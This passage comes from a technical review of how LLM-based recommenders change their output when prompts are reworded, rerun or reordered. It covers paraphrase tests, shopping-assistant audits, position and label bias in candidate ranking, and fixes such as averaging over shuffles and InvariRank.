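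Title format determines which films share a branch of the tree. After normalization, 715 titles, or 18.4% of the catalogue, began with the same token, presumably "The". In the original format no opening token covered more than 1.8% of the catalogue. An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose a model gives *Heat* a probability of 30%, *The Matrix* 25% and *The Piano* 25%, and divides the remaining 20% among films whose titles have no article:

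| Title format | Most probable opening token | Film that greedy decoding selects |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized | "The", 50% | *The Matrix* or *The Piano*, 25% each |
| Original | "Heat", 30% | *Heat*, 30% |

The model's preferences among the films are the same in both rows. With normalized titles, *The Matrix* and *The Piano* both start with "The", so their probabilities add together at the first step. Greedy decoding therefore picks "The" and can't return to *Heat* afterwards.

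Goksu and colleagues do not attribute the whole gain to the tree, because the title format also changed the token sequences the model learned during fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be due to chance. The comparison is between two separately trained systems, so it does not test what would happen if a user typed "The Matrix" into a system trained on "Matrix, The".

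*Beyond Fixed Depths and Widths* (Liu, Collins and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that the shape of the tree matters. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to recommend Amazon products by generating a sequence of keywords for each. Their decoder uses beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial sequences at each step. The right product can appear only if its sequence survives every step. If a sequence has a 90% chance of surviving each of four steps, its overall chance is 66%.

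The researchers reordered the keywords from an existing system to reduce the number of branches at the root of the tree. For toys, the average number fell from 2,085 to 373. Accuracy improved by 7.7% to 9.1% across three product categories, although each product kept the same keywords. Reordering keywords also changes the training sequences, so this result is ambiguous in the same way as the MovieLens result.

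The two findings also seem to conflict, since fewer branches at the root helped with Amazon products, whereas the better MovieLens format spread films over more opening tokens. The difference may depend on how informative the first token is. A keyword such as "stove" narrows the search to a group of related products, but "The" gives almost no information about a film and leaves hundreds of titles to choose from at the next step. Beam search can also keep a second opening token as a candidate, which greedy decoding can't. Neither paper tests this explanation.

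### Wording as a clue to the user

Some paraphrases carry information about the person who wrote them. A request for "films" instead of "movies" may suggest a British user, and a model that has learned which words go with which tastes could change its recommendations to match. Lacalamita notes that grammar and dialect can signal a user's linguistic or social background.

Models change their lists when a prompt states the user's gender or age, or when it is in a different dialect. An ordinary rewording may also change the list because the model associates the wording with a group of users, but this is an inference. A dialect version of a prompt also has different tokens, which could alter the list without any such association. Lacalamita describes another possibility that would not require the association either, that training on human preferences rewards standard English and makes models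 drift toward standard answers when a prompt departs from it. One way to test for the association would be to replace "movies" with "films" and check whether the list moves toward the one the model gives when the prompt says the user is British.

### Different wording, different web pages

If an assistant searches the web, a reworded request can lead to different search queries, which can return pages about different products. Jack and colleagues argue that this amplifies the effect of rewording in shopping assistants. They cite earlier research in which small changes to a query made retrieval markedly worse, and rewriting queries before the search recovered some of the lost stability.

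In the paper's own data, retrieval varies even when the prompt stays the same. Between reruns, the sets of websites that gpt-5.4-mini retrieved had a Jaccard similarity of 0.40 or 0.47, depending on the reasoning setting. For claude-sonnet-4-6, the values were 0.63 and 0.74. Claude's recommendations were also more stable, which is consistent with the argument. Within Claude, however, the setting with more stable retrieval had slightly less stable recommendations (0.59 against 0.61), although the paper describes it as the most stable in both retrieval and recommendations.

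Jack and colleagues did not test both wordings with the same retrieved pages, so it remains an inference that retrieval amplifies the difference in recommendations. Giving the model the same saved pages for both wordings would show how much of the difference remains when retrieval cannot vary.

### Whether longer reasoning removes the problem

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. More reasoning could plausibly make wording matter less when a task has one correct answer, as in a maths problem, because different lines of reasoning can lead to it. But recommendation rarely has one correct answer. Jack and colleagues point out that many products may suit a given buyer, so the reasoning has no single result to converge on.

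Reasoning also creates more near-ties because it adds text. If tokens changed independently at the rate found in the batching experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would contain at least one change about 85% of the time, compared with 25% for a list of 150 tokens. Most of these changes would be harmless, but any of them could redirect the reasoning.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning on a maths problem, a small change to the prompt can change the answer. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, by suppressing one seemingly unimportant word in the prompt. Among the questions where the method found such a word, the reasoning changed in substance for 29.4% and the final answer for 23.0%. Wrong answers became right more often (13.5% of questions) than right answers became wrong (4.6%).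 In more than half of the cases, the two responses first diverged at an ordinary word rather than a number, logical term or name.

*Chaos in reason* (2026) tracked the hidden states of models during written reasoning and found that two paths that began close together moved apart as the text grew. Paths that diverge internally could still end in the same recommendations. When Jack and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to high, paraphrase similarity barely changed. Overall, the evidence gives no strong reason to expect that longer reasoning would make recommendations independent of wording.

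## What paraphrase tests have found

Few experiments have reworded a recommendation request and compared the two lists, and fewer still have also rerun the original request to measure how much the list changes without rewording. A 2026 study of shopping questions provides the most direct evidence. Light rewording replaced more than half of the recommended brands, while rerunning the same question replaced a quarter to a third. Most other tests omit the rerun or change more than the wording.

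### Testing without a correct answer

Software testers normally compare a program's output with the correct output, but a recommender has no single correct list. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by running a program on two related inputs and checking a relation between the outputs. For example, if a calculator gives different answers for 3 × 7 and 7 × 3, a tester can tell it is faulty without knowing the right answer. For a recommender, the relation could be that rewording a request changes the list no more than rerunning the original does.

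When a relation fails, the test does not show which output is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives an example in which a model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The model correctly answered "neutral" for one input but answered "entailment" for a related one, which broke the relation.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) collected 191 such relations from the literature on language tasks, then ran about 560,000 tests with 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. According to the paper, some failures are false alarms, because a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning and two different outputs can both be acceptable. Two different recommendation lists are often both acceptable, so a failed relation shows that a recommender is unstable, but not that either list is bad.

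### An early test on GPT-3.5

The 2024 test of GPT-3.5 by Khirbat and colleagues, now history, was an early use of metamorphic testing on an LLM recommender. Besides rescaling the ratings of the 20 films in each prompt, the researchers inserted random words or spaces, and compared the resulting lists with one from the unchanged prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Kendall's tau | RBO | Share of films in common |
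|---|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Ratings multiplied, e.g. 2/5 to 4/10 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ratings shifted, e.g. 2/5 to 3/6 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Random words inserted | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

None of the four is a natural paraphrase. The inserted spaces also broke up film titles, turning *Miss Congeniality* into "Miss Conge n ialit y", so the model may have lost information about the user's taste. The random words produced phrases such as "a banana recommender system". The published example of that prompt also adds an instruction to give one film per line without explanation, so it differs from the original in two ways.

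Even multiplying the ratings changes their meaning slightly. The prompt still gives 1 as the lowest score, so a film rated 1/5, the lowest possible rating, becomes 2/10, the second lowest. Shifting the ratings avoids this flaw because its prompt gives 2 as the lowest score and 6 as the highest. Shifting produced almost the same results, so the flaw does not explain the drop.

The shifted ratings come closest to a true paraphrase. With 20 films in the prompt, they replaced about 18% of the recommended films, compared with 4% for a rerun of the same prompt. However, reruns were unusually stable at that length. With ten films in the prompt, a rerun replaced 19% of the recommendations, about as many as the shifted ratings did with 20.

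### Shopping questions

Jack and colleagues tested ordinary rewordings on assistants that search the web in May 2026. They started from about 20 questions about business software, professional services and consumer products, and varied each in five ways. Two of the variations were cosmetic, replacing a word with a synonym or recasting the question as an instruction or a comparison. The other three could change the request by altering a modifier ("AI CRM"), the region or language, or the level of detail ("CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people").

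They ran each version 20 times on gpt-5.4-mini at low and high reasoning effort and on claude-sonnet-4-6 at low effort, about 6,000 runs in total. For the rerun baseline, they ran 50 other questions 30 times each, within one day, on the same three set-ups and on claude-sonnet-4-6 at high effort, for another 6,000 runs.

| Comparison | Jaccard similarity | Share of the list replaced |
|---|---|---|
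| Same question, same set-up | 0.50–0.61 | 24–33% |
| Same question, GPT against Claude | 0.33 | 50% |
| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 | 55% |
| Added constraint | 0.135 | 76% |

The last column is calculated using the conversion for lists of equal length. The printed 33–38% understated the effect of wording, so the first row gives the corrected range. After this correction, the share of the list replaced is 22 to 31 percentage points higher with cosmetic rewording than with rerunning the same prompt, instead of 17 to 22 points higher.

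The researchers also say that rewording a question changes the list more than switching to the other company's model. Their data cannot establish this, because the 95% confidence interval for cosmetic rewording (0.215 to 0.361) includes 0.33, the value for switching models. The interval is wide because the thousands of runs cover only about 20 questions, with roughly two cosmetic variants each.

A more serious weakness is that the baseline comes from different questions. If the 20 reworded questions concerned markets with many similar brands, even exact reruns would have produced less similar lists, and wording would explain only part of the gap. For wording to have no effect at all, exact reruns of these questions would need a similarity of about 0.29, roughly half of what the researchers measured on the other 50. That seems unlikely, but the researchers could have checked, since they ran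 every version 20 times and already had the data for a matched baseline.

The estimated gap also depends on the mix of models. The baselines of the three set-ups used for paraphrases average 0.55, so the best single estimate of the gap is about 0.26. The paper does not break down the paraphrase result by model, so it is unclear whether Claude, whose results vary less between reruns, is also less affected by rewording.

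List length could account for some of the gap, because the cosmetic variants include requests for both one product and several. A separate result for synonyms, such as "best" and "top", would avoid this problem, but the paper combines the results for synonyms and structural changes.

The figure of 0.135 for added constraints should not count as instability, because a new constraint makes a new request. Added constraints changed the lists more than cosmetic rewording did, which is a sign of responsiveness, though the study did not check whether the new brands suited the new requests. The figure also combines changes of country with changes of language, although a French translation of the same request is closer to a paraphrase than to a new constraint.

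Finally, the authors' employer has a commercial interest in the subject, and the paper criticizes tools that track brands with a fixed set of prompts. An independent replication would therefore be useful, preferably over several days and with more questions.

### Reasoning effort

More reasoning did little to stabilize these recommendations. When Jack and colleagues raised reasoning effort from low to high, rerun similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.54 for gpt-5.4-mini and fell from 0.61 to 0.59 for claude-sonnet-4-6. Similarity between paraphrases changed by at most 0.05 in either direction for gpt-5.4-mini; to save money, the researchers did not run this test on Claude at high effort. A gain of 0.05 would close only about a fifth of the gap between paraphrase similarity and rerun similarity.

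The researchers also compared low-effort with high-effort answers to the same question. Their Jaccard similarity was 0.59 for GPT and 0.64 for Claude, higher than between reruns at either setting. Sampling error aside, this is impossible if both calculations use the same questions and method, because the average similarity between two groups of runs cannot exceed the mean of the averages within them. The calculations must therefore differ in a way the paper does not explain, so this comparison adds little to the evidence on reasoning effort.

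### Identical questions in consumer apps

Jack and colleagues accessed the models through an application programming interface (API), the connection that software developers use. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) instead tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the AI summaries that appear with search results) as shoppers see them. They took 117 product questions written by real users and submitted each one three times without rewording it or logging in, typically about two hours apart.

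The recommended products had an average Jaccard similarity between repeats of 0.42 for AI Overviews, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.18 for ChatGPT, so repeating a question to ChatGPT replaced about 70% of the list. The analysis overstated the change because it treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. It could also count a switch from one Samsung phone to another as a change, whereas Jack and colleagues compared brands.

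Even so, the similarity between ChatGPT's answers to identical questions was lower than the 0.288 that Jack and colleagues measured for reworded ones. If someone asked ChatGPT for "the best phone" and then "the top phone" and got two very different lists, they could not tell whether the wording had made any difference.

The audit also suggests that API results may not apply to consumer apps. When the researchers sent the same question to ChatGPT's app and its API a fraction of a second apart, the two answers shared on average only 12% of their cited websites. For Gemini, the figure was 15%. ChatGPT's app does not show which model it uses, so some of the difference may arise because the app and the API used different models.

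### Changing lists, recurring favourites

The same leading brands can keep appearing even when the similarity between lists is low. Search Engine Journal reports an experiment by SparkToro, an audience-research company, in which 142 people wrote their own requests for headphones for a family member who travels. The requests had a semantic similarity score of only 0.081, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers.

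An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose every answer recommends six brands, and each of four leading brands appears in two-thirds of the answers, independently of the others. If the remaining places go to minor brands that never repeat, the average Jaccard similarity between two answers is only 0.19. Each shopper's list is unpredictable, but the leading brands' overall exposure is stable.

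The precision of an average depends mainly on how many wordings are sampled, not on how many are possible. With 142 independently written requests, the estimate for a brand that appears in 60% of answers has a standard error of at most about four percentage points. This counts against Jack and colleagues' argument that using more prompts is unlikely to fix brand tracking because buyers can phrase a request in far more ways than any tracker could try. It is harder to collect wordings that represent real buyers. Goodwin, writing for Search Engine Land, lists the number of prompts needed to represent a market among the questions SparkToro's experiment left open.

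Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, also found persistent favourites in three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They asked 207 questions on each of ten topics and identified the brand, place or institution that each model recommended most often. On average across the topics, each model's favourite was among its first five recommendations in 70% to 76% of answers. Samsung appeared in at least 91% of answers about smartphones, but no model recommended its favourite city for a weekend trip in more than 51% of answers.

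GPT-4o generated these questions for nine kinds of consumer, including people on a budget and people concerned about the environment, so they were not paraphrases. The researchers checked them by hand. If a model recommends the same brand whatever the consumer wants, it may be responding poorly to the consumer's needs. Tesla, for instance, appeared in about nine out of ten answers about electric cars, although some of the questions were for buyers looking for a low price.

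### Film and song requests

In September 2026, Gan and Dong published the most recent of these tests to use real user histories. As a control for their tests of stated gender and age, they reworded the instruction in three ways. One version replaced "recommend" with "choose", another told the model to infer the viewer's preferences first, and the third was more formal. They kept each user's history of 25 films or songs the same and used up to 600 users from each dataset.

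They measured the change in each top 20 as 1 − RBO, so 0 means that the list stayed the same. The averages over the three rewordings were:

| Model | Films (MovieLens 1M) | Songs (Last.fm 1K) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.611 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.576 |

Two lists that shared half their items at every depth would score 0.5. These are large changes for such mild rewordings. However, Gan and Dong do not report the temperature or any rerun of the original prompt, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the wording. Running the original prompt once more for each user would have shown how much the lists change without rewording. If that change were 0.10, wording would account for most of the total, but if it were 0.40, wording would add only 0.05 to 0.21.

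The same gap undermines comparisons between models. GPT-5.6 Terra's lists changed most on both datasets and those of the much smaller Qwen3-8B changed least, but GPT may vary more from run to run. Gan and Dong attribute the larger changes for songs to a larger catalogue, in which small differences in wording reorder many candidates, but run-to-run variation could also be larger for songs. The gap matters less for their tests of stated identity, because random variation affects those lists as well as the reworded ones.

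### Prompt design and accuracy

Kusano and colleagues tested prompt design on a larger scale in 2025, but they measured accuracy instead of the similarity of lists. They compared 23 types of prompt on eight datasets and 12 models. Each model ranked ten candidates, one of which the user had chosen, and the score was NDCG@3, for which a random order averages about 0.21. These are results for some of the prompts on three of the cheaper models, each with 1,600 users:

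| Prompt | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 0.458 | 0.439 | 0.432 |
| Adds "You are Frederick" | 0.448 | 0.437 | 0.426 |
| Gives the whole prompt twice | 0.428 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| Asks the model to rephrase the task first | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.445 |
| Prescribes steps of observation, thought and action | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.369 |

Only the first two changes leave the task unchanged, and neither is a paraphrase. The meaningless name lowered accuracy by at most 0.010, while repeating the prompt helped Llama and harmed both GPT models. Prescribed steps produced the best result on two models and the worst on the third, GPT-4o mini. One cause is that GPT-4o mini ranked three or fewer candidates in 21.5% of its answers to that prompt, and the researchers filled the remaining places at random. A prompt's effect on one model therefore doesn't reliably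 predict its effect on another.

The study provides little evidence that extra reasoning improves recommendations. Adding "Let's think step by step" left accuracy almost unchanged on these three models. Among more expensive models, the reasoning model o3 was no more accurate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and cost more, and switching on Claude's thinking mode sometimes reduced accuracy. Kusano and colleagues recommend the simple prompt for Claude because more complex ones cost more for about the same accuracy.

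Because steady accuracy can hide changing lists, the tiny effect of the name "Frederick" is compatible with many changed rankings.

### Explanations of recommendations

An LLM recommender can also explain its choices, and the explanation may change even if the recommended item does not. *RobustExplain* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The study altered the user's history instead of the prompt's wording, for example by adding random purchases or shuffling the order, and compared the explanations for the same item before and after. Its score combines similarity of vocabulary, key terms, phrasing and length, and identical texts score 1. The average was about 0.51, with 0.53 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the two smallest.

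The researchers conclude that the explanations are only moderately robust, but they do not report how much the explanations differ when the model is rerun on an unchanged history. Their results suggest that much of the difference would appear in such reruns too. The average score was 0.533 for the mildest alterations and 0.524 for the most severe. If the alterations were the main cause, the severe ones should have lowered the score much more.

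Part of the remaining difference may be desirable, since an explanation that cites a user's purchases should change when the purchases do. The data are also artificial, with 200 invented products and explanations for 20 invented users.

### Open-ended lists and fixed catalogues

The largest changes in these studies come from open-ended requests, in which the model can recommend anything it knows or finds on the web. Results for a fixed catalogue or a candidate list can look much more stable, partly because lists drawn from fewer items overlap more by chance. Two random selections of ten items from 20 candidates have an average Jaccard similarity of about a third, higher than the 0.288 for reworded shopping questions. The average is close to zero when the items come from a catalogue of thousands. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many items were available.

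A larger set of items to choose from also creates more near-ties. Suppose two places in a five-item list always go to clear favourites, and the other three are filled at random from a group of equally suitable items. If that group has four items, the average similarity between two lists is 0.75. If it has 30 items, the average is 0.30, although the model's preferences are just as clear.

With random decoding, recommendations become less similar across reruns of the same prompt as well as across paraphrases, whereas with greedy decoding they become less similar only across paraphrases. Evaluators can distinguish these two cases by comparing paraphrases with reruns on the same catalogue, but not by comparing raw similarity scores from different studies.

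Candidate lists can also make the task artificially easy. Kusano and colleagues mostly drew the nine wrong candidates at random from items the user had not chosen, so the right one may stand out enough that the model still picks it when the prompt is reworded. Candidates that a real service had already selected for the user would be harder to tell apart.

Open-ended answers add variation that has little to do with preferences. They can differ in length or use different names for the same product. Web search can supply different pages each time, though it does not determine every recommendation. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman et al., 2026) found no trace of the brand in the recorded search queries, websites or snippets for about half of claude-sonnet-4-6's recommendations and 21% to 29% of gpt-5.4-mini's. These brands may have come from the model's memory or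 from the full text of the pages, which the researchers did not record.

A fixed catalogue removes the problem of names if the model returns item labels, and it makes fine-tuning on that catalogue practical. Developers can then train the model on several wordings of the same request, as Goksu and colleagues did, and this training may itself make the recommendations more stable. None of these studies tested one model on the same rewordings with and without a fixed catalogue, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the catalogue rather than from the models and the questions.

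## How the order of items in the prompt changes the ranking

Listing the candidates in the prompt keeps a recommender within its catalogue, but the list has to be in some order, and language models often return a different ranking when that order changes. If a program shuffles ten films before asking a model to rank them for a viewer, the ranking should stay the same, because the films, the viewer's history and the request have not changed. An exception is a service that first sorts the candidates by estimated fit, because their order then carries information.

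Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, trace the effect of order to two features of most language models. The first is that attention, the operation through which a token takes in information from other tokens, only runs backwards. The first candidate's tokens take in the instruction and the history, while the tenth candidate's tokens also take in the nine candidates before it. The second is that attention depends on the distance between tokens, and a candidate at the end of the list is further from the viewer's history than one at the start. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, add that attention tends to weaken with distance, so late candidates are less strongly connected to the description they should match.

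### Position bias and label bias

Many prompts label the candidates A, B, C and so on, and ask for the labels in order of preference. A model can favour an item because of its place in the list (position bias) or because of its label (label bias, which Du and Liu call token bias). If the first item is always labelled A, a test cannot separate the two biases.

Du and Liu separated the effect of a CV's position from the effect of its label in a recruitment system that ranks 15 CVs, one of which matches the job. They fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, then moved the matching CV through all 15 positions while keeping the other CVs in the same relative order. With labels in alphabetical order, the model did best when the match came first. This advantage disappeared when they shuffled the labels, so that the first CV could be labelled G or M. Much of the apparent position bias was therefore due to the label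 A.

Another test changed only the label of the matching CV. It received one of six capital letters, while the other 14 CVs kept the same lower-case letters throughout. The model did best with the label A when the matching CV was in first place, D when it was in fourth, and G when it was in seventh. So the model did best when the label's place in the alphabet matched the CV's place in the list, rather than always doing best with A. An average over all places would hide this.

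A simpler test uses two separate shuffles:

- For position bias, attach each label to its item and shuffle the labelled items.
- For label bias, keep the items in the same order and shuffle only the labels.

Testing for order effects requires shuffling both the items and their labels. If a model always favours the item labelled A, and *Heat* keeps that label in every shuffle, *Heat* gets the same unfair advantage each time and the rankings agree perfectly despite the bias.

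### The shuffle test

The standard procedure is to shuffle a user's candidates T times, have the model rank them each time, and calculate Kendall's tau, which measures the agreement between two orderings, for every pair of rankings. There are T(T − 1)/2 pairs of rankings, or 45 for T = 10. The user's score is the average tau over these pairs, and the system's score is the average over users. If the average tau is τ, an average of (1 − τ)/2 of the item pairs change order between two rankings.

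Bito and colleagues applied this test in 2025 to Llama 3.3 70B without recommendation training. On MovieLens 1M, the average tau was 0.71 for 10 candidates, 0.59 for 20 and 0.51 for 30. On Amazon Books, it was 0.63, 0.52 and 0.49 for the same numbers of candidates. The tau of 0.59 for 20 films means that about 39 of the 190 pairs changed order between shuffles.

Some of that change would have happened without shuffling, because the model sampled its output. The paper reports no baseline for rerunning the same prompt, but a side experiment provides a rough one. To test the effect of popularity, the researchers alternated popular and obscure films in lists of ten and did not shuffle them, so the model received identical prompts. Tau was 0.90, compared with 0.71 for ordinary shuffled lists of ten. The two conditions used different candidates, but the comparison suggests that about a third of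 the apparent instability was random variation.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, point out that a bias towards the first option can look like indifference. This is a particular risk when testers record only the top choice. If an assistant always picks the first of two products and each product comes first half the time, each wins 50% of the trials. Testers have to break down the choices by position to see the bias.

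A few shuffles may be enough to estimate average stability over many users, but not to identify which users have unstable rankings. In *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, Du (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on films and short videos, measuring each user's instability on two orders of 20 candidates and again on four new orders. The two measurements had a rank correlation of −0.06 to 0.28. The correlation rose to 0.60 to 0.72 when the four orders included the original two, mainly because the two measurements then shared data. A service that plans to use extra computation for "unstable" users should therefore check its selection on new shuffles.

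### Larger models, reasoning and instructions

Newer models are less sensitive to order on questions with a correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to each of the four answer positions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek-V4, it was 8.1 points, but 1.5 when the prompt asked the model to think step by step. The answer labels stayed in alphabetical order, so these gaps combine position bias and label bias. In Chinese, however, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

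Two studies found that the order of items in the prompt can change how an LLM recommender ranks them. In *Reasoning to Rank*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lists of 20 musical products, with the correct product in first, tenth or last place. The model ranked that product noticeably higher when it came first. In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and shuffled lists of films 50 times. Between 10% and 14% of the unsuitable films they tested normally ranked outside the top five but entered it in at least one shuffle. This share did not fall steadily as models grew.

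The direction of the bias also varies. Buecheler and colleagues' shopping assistants chose the first option too often. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), however, found that 13 of 17 models were sensitive to the order of matched products and usually favoured the second one they viewed. A correction designed for one model could therefore worsen the bias in another.

Asking the model to ignore the order does little to reduce the effect of position. Zhang and colleagues tried five such instructions on a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. Moving an unsuitable film from the best to the worst place in the prompt changed its average rank by 3.1 places with the original instruction and by 2.9 to 3.2 places with the five others. Their ranker scores the candidates without writing any text, so the instruction to reason step by step could not produce any reasoning. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*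 (2025) also found that telling shopping agents to disregard position did not significantly reduce its effect.

### Rankings as pairwise preferences

Average tau shows how much rankings disagree, but not whether they add up to a coherent order of preference. Suppose a model ranks films A, B and C after each of three shuffles:

| Shuffle | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

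A beats B in two of the three rankings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. These majorities form a cycle, so any single ranking of the films contradicts at least one of them, and the model has no single preferred film.

Now suppose the model returns A, B, C twice and C, B, A once. The average tau is still −0.33, but two of the three rankings put A above B and B above C, so together they support the order A, B, C.

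Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, measure both kinds of inconsistency. For every pair of candidates, they calculate the share of shuffles in which one beats the other. To compute global preference inconsistency (GPI), they find the single order that best fits these shares, then average over all pairs the share of rankings that contradict it. GPI is 0.44 for the cycle and 0.33 for the second example. Because GPI can be above zero without a cycle, a high value does not prove that cycles exist. The paper does not count cycles.

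Pairwise preference instability (PPI) measures how much the relative ranking of two items, A and B, depends on their positions in the prompt. It divides the input list into regions such as head, middle and tail, and calculates how often A ranks above B for each combination of regions. The pair's PPI is the highest of these shares minus the lowest. If A always ranks above B when A is in the head and B is in the tail, but never when their positions are reversed, the PPI is 1. Three regions give nine combinations, so the 20 shuffles in this study give only about two rankings for each. One unusual ranking can therefore raise a pair's PPI considerably.

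The researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on MovieLens-32M and Amazon Books. They read rankings from token probabilities instead of sampling text, so only the shuffling could change them. These are the results for Llama with 25 films:

| Method | HR@5 | Average tau | GPI | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking | 55.6% | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Average of three shuffles | 54.8% | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
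| Choosing one film at a time | 56.3% | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Calibration | 59.2% | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.83 |

The four methods rank in the same order by tau, GPI and PPI for all three models on both datasets. Part of this agreement follows from the math, because average tau and GPI can both be calculated from the same pairwise shares.

Calibration estimates from trial runs how position affects the model's choices and then corrects for it. It was the most accurate method, with the highest hit rate in all six combinations of model and dataset, but its rankings were the least consistent. It also gave each input position a roughly equal chance of reaching the top five, though random ranking would do the same.

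The conflict with accuracy may be smaller for better rankers. Every list contained at least one right answer, so a random order would have an HR@5 of at least 20%. The methods reached only 21% to 26% on books, so even a very unstable ranking could not lose much accuracy.

### Averaging over shuffles

The simplest remedy is to have the model rank the candidates in several shuffled orders and combine the rankings, often with a Borda count. With 25 candidates, the first item in each ranking gets 24 points, the second 23 and the last none, and the totals determine the final order. In the three-film cycle above, every film gets three points, so they tie. Combining the rankings also does not remove label bias if each item keeps the same label across shuffles.

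In the 2025 test on Llama 3.3 70B, combining three rankings raised tau from 0.59 to 0.72 for 20 films and from 0.52 to 0.67 for 20 books. It tripled the number of model calls but changed NDCG@5 by at most 0.02 at any list length. When Zhang and colleagues averaged their fine-tuned Llama's scores over 20 shuffles, NDCG@10 rose from 0.829 to 0.848, using 20 times the compute.

Another approach is to ask the model for one item, remove it from the list, and repeat until none are left. On the same lists of 20, this raised tau to 0.75 for films and 0.72 for books. NDCG@5 rose from 0.50 to 0.58 for films but fell from 0.60 to 0.53 for books. The calls have to run one after another, and longer lists need more of them.

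### Removing position from the computation

InvariRank, the method in *One Pass, Any Order*, changes the model so that it cannot use the order of the candidates. It works as follows:

1. The prompt contains the instruction and the history, followed by the candidates.
2. A mask blocks attention between candidates. Each candidate's tokens can take in the instruction, the history and earlier tokens of the same candidate.
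3. Every candidate starts from the same position number. If the instruction and history fill positions 1 to 400 and each title has ten tokens, an ordinary model numbers the first title 401–410 and the 25th 641–650. InvariRank numbers every title 401–410.
4. The score of a candidate is the average log probability of its tokens, and sorting the scores gives the ranking.

Fine-tuning then teaches the model to score suitable items above unsuitable ones, with more weight on mistakes that would lower NDCG most. Bito and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with untrained models, using Llama 3.2 3B and lists of 25:

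| Method | Films: tau | Films: NDCG@10 | Books: tau | Books: NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one ranking | 0.54 | 0.238 | 0.60 | 0.154 |
| Untrained, averaged over shuffles | 0.69 | 0.245 | 0.73 | 0.167 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.89 | 0.849 | 0.78 | 0.411 |
| InvariRank | 0.99 | 0.817 | 0.98 | 0.387 |

Ordinary fine-tuning is the fair baseline for InvariRank, because training accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. InvariRank's NDCG@10 is 0.02 to 0.03 below that baseline, but its rankings are nearly perfectly stable. The mask contributes more to this stability than the shared numbering does. On films, tau was 0.92 with the mask alone and 0.54 with shared numbering alone. In theory, the full method should reach a tau of exactly 1. The remaining differences probably come from rounding, which can reverse nearly tied items.

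Zhang and colleagues tested the design independently on the same base model and found a larger loss of accuracy. On films, tau rose from 0.85 to 0.99 and NDCG@10 fell from 0.829 to 0.784. On books, tau rose from 0.56 to 0.99 and NDCG@10 fell from 0.618 to 0.510. On fashion, tau rose from 0.66 to 0.98 and NDCG@10 fell from 0.449 to 0.424. They also tried a version that left the model's structure unchanged and added a training penalty whenever two shuffles produced different scores. This gave a tau of 0.91 to 0.98. Its NDCG@10 was higher than the first design's on books (0.552) but slightly lower on films (0.777).

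One likely reason for the loss is that the mask prevents the model from comparing candidates. Each score depends only on the history and the item, as if each candidate were in a separate prompt, so it cannot reflect that two candidates are nearly identical. Du and Liu's system allows limited comparison by letting the first ten tokens of each CV exchange information with other CVs, while the remaining tokens receive information only from their own CV. The CVs also share position numbers, and training uses random labels.

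With labels shuffled, the gap in mean reciprocal rank between the best and worst prompt positions for the matching CV fell from 0.208 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.014. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the right item's rank. Overall accuracy on this measure rose from 0.768 to 0.838. Stability therefore need not reduce accuracy, although ordinary fine-tuning was a weak baseline here because it used lists of four and the test used lists of 15.

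### The order of the history

The ranking should be allowed to depend on the order of the viewer's history. Someone who watched horror films last year and family films this month may want something different from a person who watched them in the reverse order. InvariRank therefore keeps the history in sequence and removes only the order of the candidates.

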